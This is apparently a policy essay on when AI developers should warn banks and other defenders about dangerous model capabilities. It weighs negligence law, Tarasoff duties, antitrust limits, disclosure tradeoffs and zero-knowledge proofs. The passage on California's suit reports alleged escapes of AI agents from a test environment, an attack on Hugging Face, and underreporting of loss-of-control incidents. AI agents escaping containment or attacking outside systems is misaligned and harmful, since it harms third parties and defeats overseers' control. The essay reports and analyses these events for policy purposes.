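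The developer could argue that the thief would otherwise have used another company's model. This is a good reply to a claim that the developer should not have released its model, but a weaker reply to a claim that it should have warned the bank, because a bank that drops its voice check is safe from every cloning tool. However, the more tools there are, the easier it is to argue that the bank should have known about the danger anyway.

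The thief's crime comes between the model's release and the loss. Courts increasingly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse, and a developer that had tested its model against voice checks could hardly deny foreseeing it. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have sometimes protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought it would be bad for society to hold them liable. Each US state has its own negligence law, so the same bank might get a trial in one state but not in another.

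The kind of harm may be the biggest obstacle, because the bank has lost money without any injury or physical damage. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, for fear that one mistake could lead to unlimited claims. In 2019 California's Supreme Court used this reasoning to reject claims by businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak forced nearby residents to move away.

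Banks have faced the same obstacle after thieves stole card numbers from shops. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected banks' claims against the supermarket chain Schnucks, although in 2014 a judge in Minnesota had let banks pursue a negligence claim against Target. A bank that buys services from an AI developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by negotiating a contract that requires the developer to warn it.

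Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for failing to warn. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes such claims under both negligence and product liability, the law on dangerous goods. Failure to warn is also one of the ten counts in Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. A bank would have trouble bringing a product liability claim, since it never bought or used the voice model and courts have often declined to treat software as a product.

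Even a strong case would do little to help the bank before the theft. Lawsuits can take years, and most viable claims settle without a judgment that other developers could learn from. The threat of a lawsuit might still persuade a cautious developer to send a warning that takes little effort.

### Whether *Tarasoff* protects a whole class of banks

The California *Tarasoff* ruling is the best-known American precedent for a duty to protect strangers. A patient at a University of California hospital told his therapist that he planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The hospital alerted the campus police, who questioned him and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her or her family, and he later killed her.

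California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to "reasonably identifiable victims" must take reasonable care to protect them. Under the current California statute, a therapist can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect and 17 that permit therapists to disclose threats.

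Lior considers extending the duty to AI companies that learn of a dangerous user. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended a user in British Columbia over disturbing conversations but did not alert the authorities, because it saw no immediate risk of severe harm. In February 2026 that person killed eight people and then herself. Like the therapist in *Tarasoff*, the company had information about a particular person, but it may not have known who the victims would be.

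A developer about to release a voice model knows of no particular criminal or victim. Courts disagree about whether the duty covers victims who can't be identified in advance. In 1980 California's Supreme Court declined to extend it to a neighborhood after a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified local child and then killed one. The court thought general warnings would do little to make families safer. In the same year a federal court in Nebraska allowed a broader duty after a patient fired into a crowded nightclub. Vermont's Supreme Court later applied the duty to property, in a case about a patient who burned down a barn.

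The banks that use voice checks are easier to identify than the children in a neighborhood, because the companies that sell the checks know their customers. A bank can also respond to a warning by switching off the check. Both facts are reasons to treat banks as an identifiable group, but neither gives a developer the relationship with a dangerous person on which *Tarasoff* relied. Extending the duty this far would create a new one, and California's courts seem unlikely to do that.

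The *Tarasoff* precedent fits better after a model is released. Suppose a developer sees one customer cloning the voices of dozens of people and practicing a particular bank's security phrase. The developer knows of a suspicious user and a likely victim, and can call the bank. But *Tarasoff* concerned violence, so a court would have to extend it to fraud.

Any duty that depends on knowledge might also discourage developers from seeking that knowledge. Lior warns that companies could avoid monitoring users so that they don't learn anything that obliges them to act, though she expects courts to reject willful blindness. A developer could similarly skip testing its model against voice checks. A law that required testing as well as warning would remove that incentive.

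### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

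Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

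The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, though an unfair-competition claim can rest on a violation of another law. Failure to warn is not a separate claim either, but Bonta's accusation that OpenAI hid its problems is similar to one, because people who believed the company's assurances had less reason to protect themselves.

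Bonta's main argument is that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay for their own protection against unsafe experiments by AI companies. On that view, OpenAI should have contained its agents, and a warning that they might escape would not have been enough. That argument is easier to make about an experiment that went wrong than about a released voice model, which threatens banks even when it works as intended.

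Bonta wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. Counting violations another way, for instance by the number of people misled, could produce a far larger sum. For defenders, the order could matter more than the money if it required OpenAI to notify victims promptly. Requiring warnings about capabilities that have not yet harmed anyone would take a broader order.

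### What a warning does to the bank that receives it

A warning can change who pays for a theft. When a thief sends money from a business account, US state law generally makes the bank bear the loss unless it used a "commercially reasonable" security procedure. A business customer could cite an official warning about cloned voices as evidence that the bank's voice check no longer met this standard. For consumers, federal rules already put most of the loss from unauthorized electronic transfers on the bank.

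On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed Chair Jerome Powell met with bank chiefs to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, writes in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* that the meeting produced no written record. Shah argues that if hackers later break into one of the banks, its lawyers will have to argue about what the warning required without an official account of what anyone said.

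Shah's most direct concern is board oversight. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, must make a good-faith effort to monitor major risks and respond to red flags. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream maker that had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. No court has decided whether a personal warning from Bessent and Powell is a red flag.

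Such claims are hard to win. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed oversight suits over major hacks at the hotel group Marriott and the software company SolarWinds because the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith. A bank should be fairly safe if its chief executive passed on the warning and its board discussed it. It would be in a worse position if the chief executive told nobody, whether or not there were minutes of the meeting.

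Securities law creates a different problem, because a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to describe how they manage material cybersecurity risks. Investors could argue that a bank's filings left out a danger its chief executive had heard about from the government. Without a written record, the bank would find it harder to show that it had considered the warning and reasonably decided not to disclose more. But Anthropic had announced the model's abilities the same day, so investors would need to show that the bankers learned more than the announcement revealed.

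Shah also cites the FTC Act, the main federal consumer protection law. In a case against the hotel company Wyndham, a court confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unreasonably poor data security. Whether a company's security is reasonable depends partly on what the company knows, and the bankers knew more after the meeting. For banks, this is the weakest part of Shah's argument, because the act largely exempts them from the commission's authority. Bank regulators can enforce similar standards, but one of those regulators is the Federal Reserve, whose chair gave the warning.

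### A written procedure, and the objection to it

Shah proposes that the Treasury, the bank regulators and the cybersecurity agency CISA issue joint guidance for future meetings. Officials would call a meeting when a model is much better than earlier technology at finding or exploiting flaws, someone has used that ability against software that supervised institutions run, and normal channels are inadequate. They would invite at least the most important banks and other financial institutions, and major energy and health care organizations. The top executive of each would have to attend.

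The agencies would then send participants a confidential written summary by a set deadline. Each recipient would give the summary to the board committee responsible for risk, record how it analyzed the warning, and include the findings in its regular cybersecurity assessments. Shah prefers guidance to a formal regulation because agencies can issue guidance faster and keep the summaries private.

The objection to writing things down is that opposing lawyers may obtain the document, and other institutions may treat it as a precedent that limits what regulators can do next time. Shah replies that the meeting has already limited the regulators' freedom, because each bank's lawyers are now deciding for themselves what the meeting required, and the agencies cannot correct the lawyers' mistakes.

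Shah's reply is persuasive when the warning is meant to get banks to act. A summary would protect a bank that responded sensibly and make it harder for one that did nothing to claim it had misunderstood. It could also improve the warning, since officials who have to write down which defenses are at risk may notice if they have not named any. Some executives might prefer a conversation that leaves no evidence of what they knew, which is a reason to make attendance compulsory.

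The proposal does less for smaller institutions. A community bank with a vulnerable voice check would probably not qualify for an invitation, and it would not receive a confidential summary. Regulators could send such banks a shorter version of the summary that names the failing defense and leaves out anything an attacker could use.

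## Why developers keep quiet: rivals, attackers and markets

Almost no law requires a developer to warn a bank, so the decision depends on what problems the developer expects a warning to cause. A warning can help rivals and attackers, lead to an antitrust suit, favor the companies that hear it first, or look like advertising. Some of these are good reasons to withhold a method or limit who gets a model, but they are weaker reasons not to tell a bank that its voice check no longer works.

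### Rivals and officials

Competitors learn from a warning what an unreleased model can do and often roughly when it will ship. OpenAI's August notice about Astra gave rivals almost four weeks to prepare a response, though it did not include a release date.

Developers rarely admit to withholding a warning for commercial reasons, but they are more open about withholding methods. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described the model's abilities at length but left out its size and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, realmscape quotes Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who expects researchers to start withholding their best code-breaking algorithms for "moral or commercial reasons", or under government pressure.

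A developer loses more by delaying its own work than by warning others. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several leading labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this pressure could start a race to the bottom on safety.

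A developer can warn others without delaying a release. Suppose a new voice model is expected to earn $1 million a day. Delaying it by 60 days postpones $60 million in sales. If, 60 days before the planned release, the developer instead warns the companies that sell voice-based identity checks, it needs a few days of staff time and a confidentiality agreement. Those companies need samples of cloned speech, but they don't need to know the model's price or training method. Even if one of them leaks the news, a rival learns only that another company can clone voices. Competition is a much stronger reason to keep quiet when the capability is new, as with the cryptography findings of December, because a rival then gains a lot from learning that it is possible.

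A developer may also worry about how officials will respond to bad news. According to the newsletter *AI #173*, the June ban on foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials called Dario Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they complained that he was not taking the problem seriously enough. Another developer could reasonably conclude that reporting a weakness risks a ban, though keeping quiet would not have prevented this one, since Amazon made the report. A developer that reports a problem first can at least propose its own fix.

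### What attackers learn

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a framework for judging whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They wrote it after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from software security.

Under the framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply an idea but couldn't have discovered it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Working attack code extends the zone to beginners, while a theoretical result mostly helps experts.

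Under the framework, how much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders because vendors can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

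AI can often be used to exploit weaknesses that are harder to fix than software flaws, because it can imitate people. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

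But some defenses that AI threatens are easier to replace than that habit. The table applies the framework to a bank's voice check and to a chip that checks its own software with an old signature method.

| Question | Bank voice check | Signature check built into a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn of the weakness anyway? | Yes, cloning tools are common | Perhaps not for months or years |
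| What could they do with a full method? | Little that existing tools don't already allow | Possibly forge software for every such chip |
| Does a good replacement exist? | Yes, such as a code sent to a registered device | Yes, post-quantum signatures |
| How fast can it spread? | Weeks or months | Years, as owners replace hardware |
| What can the developer safely publish? | That the check fails, and how often | Which chips to replace first, without the method |

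Publishing the weakness of the voice check clearly favors defenders. Publishing a method of attacking the chip would help attackers for years before most owners could replace it, which is a reason to withhold the method. The owners still need a warning, and they need it earlier than the bank does because replacing the chip takes so long.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like to see "rolled out across the whole field", since otherwise each researcher could justify publishing by saying that another would. This is a reasonable answer to Sam Altman's argument that withholding voice cloning would not stop others from releasing it.

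Even a warning that omits the method reveals that an attack is possible. Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, argues that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he recalls George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. This revelation matters when most experts doubt that an attack is possible. By 2024, fraudsters already knew that software could copy a voice, so OpenAI would have told them nothing new by saying so.

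### Antitrust and agreements to wait

US antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. A developer that warns a bank on its own makes no such agreement, so antitrust is a poor reason for not warning the bank. Antitrust risk arises if, for example, several developers agree to hold back their voice models until banks have replaced their voice-based identity checks.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a California federal court, seeking to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies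 asking Congress for an exemption, but say the companies cannot "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and public praise for a rival's essay is fairly weak evidence of one. But they sued within a week of the essay, which may make other developers' lawyers nervous about any joint plan.

Amodei had expected the problem, and in the essay he asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

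The request drew criticism in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was calling the effort "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, although Amodei had not described the request that way. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

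An antitrust exemption for AI also had supporters. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to attach one to a defense bill. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, backed a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and suggested prompt use of business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan.

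Another expert warned that the agencies may have no power to trade off competition against safety. The expert cited a Supreme Court case in which a professional society of engineers lost after defending its ban on competitive bidding as necessary for public safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not publish the experts' names or a count of their answers, so the survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

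Developers may not need to wait for Congress to pass an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted in July that the Justice Department and the FTC are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official said enforcers need to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

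A clearinghouse could avoid much of the risk. Suppose two developers each find that their voice models can fool the same company's voice check. Each reports this separately to the clearinghouse, which sends the company a single warning. Neither developer learns the other's release date or promises to delay its own.

### Who profits from hearing first

Early notice is valuable, so a developer that gives it to some companies will upset others. Mosk's study suggests that early access to Claude Mythos Preview roughly doubled the number of flaws that partners disclosed in their own products. A security company among them could also advertise that it had the model before its rivals.

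Most public complaints, like those from the smaller banks without Mythos, have been about unequal access. No study seems to have measured whether partners won customers from companies that were left out. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

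A developer cannot easily avoid favoring its business partners, because the companies best placed to protect others are often its customers and investors. Amazon, for example, runs systems that many businesses depend on, and it also invests in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models.

The best remedy is for the developer to restrict access to the model without restricting who receives the warning. If it tells only one seller of voice checks that cloned voices can pass them, that seller can fix its product and then advertise its competitors' weakness. Telling all the sellers at the same time prevents this.

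Cryptocurrencies pose a different problem because their value depends partly on public confidence. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google's quantum researchers, points out that an unsupported claim about breaking a currency's cryptography could itself amount to an attack. The paper therefore also explains which parts of cryptocurrencies are safe, such as the mining process that secures Bitcoin. Drake, a co-author, works for the foundation behind a currency that the findings affect, and the paper includes a statement on financial conflicts of interest. Developers could ask everyone they warn early to disclose such conflicts too.

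In December, Anthropic and OpenAI also listed what their findings did not affect, but not until three days after the first official notice, when Bitcoin was already falling.

### Warnings as marketing

A company that warns its product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, made this case against Anthropic in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote, "I feel that we were played," and argued that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models and that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what it did.

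Two months later, Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning, and that the company had since "tacked some guardrails on" and begun selling the technology to anyone who could pay. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* was also skeptical of the alarmed press coverage. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had not reported how many of the "thousands" of serious flaws found by the model anyone had validated.

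Anthropic's timing partly supports the critics. Ordinary customers had the restricted Fable 5 within ten days of the company writing that it lacked strong enough safeguards for such a release. But the UK AI Security Institute's April test and Mosk's count of newly published flaws support the central claim about the model's abilities.

The evidence for imminent disaster is weaker. The maintainers of curl rejected more than half of the published reports about it, and Mosk found no clear change in attacks. Marcus was also partly right about competitors, since within four months an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing. But if competitors are that close, defenders need the warning sooner. The absence of a disaster also doesn't show that the warning was exaggerated, because Anthropic had kept the model from most potential attackers for those two months.

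Marketing may affect which warnings developers give more than it affects whether those warnings are true. Announcing that a model is too powerful to release impresses investors, while warning that cloned voices fool certain banking products impresses nobody and may annoy customers. A company guided by publicity would issue many broad warnings and few specific ones, which is roughly what the public record of 2026 shows. A bank that suspects a warning is advertising can ask which defense failed and who outside the company has seen it fail.

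### Proving a claim without showing the method

In 2026, Google's quantum researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to support a warning whose details they wanted to keep secret. Such a proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the simple example of someone proving that they know two numbers that add up to 5 without revealing either number.

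In March, Babbush and colleagues announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher. No quantum computer of that size existed. The researchers published their estimate because people who overestimate the number of qubits needed may wait too long to replace their cryptography. They withheld the circuit, the exact sequence of operations, because an attacker might one day run it.

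The proof covered the step of the attack that needs the most computation, adding two points on the curve. The researchers first published a digital fingerprint of their secret circuit so that they could not swap it for another. They generated 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, which kept them from choosing easy ones. A public program ran the circuit on every input, checked each answer, and counted the qubits and operations. Finally, software produced a proof that the program had finished without finding an error. Anyone could check this proof without seeing the circuit.

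Passing the tests is strong evidence that the circuit works. If it failed on a share *f* of all inputs, its chance of passing every test would be

(1 − *f*)<sup>9024</sup>

This probability is practically zero for a circuit that fails 1% of the time, and about one in 8,000 for one that fails 0.1% of the time. The attack tolerates occasional errors, so the researchers did not need to prove that the circuit was perfect.

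In April, within weeks of Google's proof, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof of a circuit that seemed better than Google's. It did this without making any quantum discovery, by exploiting bugs in Google's checking program. One bug let a circuit perform operations that the program didn't count. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but anyone relying on such a proof has to trust the software as well as the mathematics.

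The secret came out on June 1, when the French researcher Schrottenloher (2026) published a complete circuit in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It used nearly as few qubits as Google's and fewer Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations. The qubits in the table are logical qubits, reliable units that each require many physical ones.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Published? |
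|---|---|---|---|
| Google's low-qubit version | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported | Yes, but no quantum computer could run it |
| Schrottenloher's low-qubit version | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes, with code |

Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, had not expected the secret to last the year. The main idea was already in a paper the team had published four months earlier on another subject, and Schrottenloher made the connection. Announcing a hidden solution also attracted people to the problem. Gidney mentions that others were setting up a public challenge as a direct result. Entrants to one such contest, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), had reduced the qubit count to 825 by late July, though with many more gates than the contest's most efficient circuit.

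Gidney concluded that the benefits of such proofs are negligible and that "we should just publish openly". That may be too harsh, since for two months defenders could plan around a correct estimate of the resources an attack would need. But not everyone believed the estimate. In *Two physics experiment questions*, the security researcher Gutmann (2026) was suspicious of the secrecy, citing the many ways people have cheated when claiming quantum code-breaking records. Schrottenloher's openly published circuit gave skeptics like him better evidence. Trail of Bits takes the middle position that a proof can show defenders why a fix is urgent but cannot replace eventually publishing the details.

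Anthropic and OpenAI could try a similar proof for the cryptography findings they withheld in December. Gidney warns in his post that criminals and spies could learn from a proof whom to threaten for the method, and he thinks publishing one would be "idiotic" if the machines needed for the attack already existed. The December attacks may need only ordinary computers. The two companies have already said publicly that they hold the findings, so a proof would add little to the danger of threats. It would also do little for defenders, because Britain's cyber centre has already confirmed that the discovery is valid, and banks instead need the names of the methods to replace.

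For most AI capabilities, an outside reviewer is more practical than a zero-knowledge proof. The proof needs a claim that a program can check, and the companies that sell voice checks keep their software secret. A testing laboratory could play 1,000 cloned voices to each product under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the share that got through. If 430 got through, banks would know the true rate to within about three percentage points, and a fraudster would learn nothing about how to make a better clone.

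A reviewer's statements are less credible if the developer can veto them, which is the problem Soghoian saw with the secrecy around the December findings. A developer can avoid this problem by agreeing, before testing begins, that the laboratory will publish its results on a fixed date, whatever they are.
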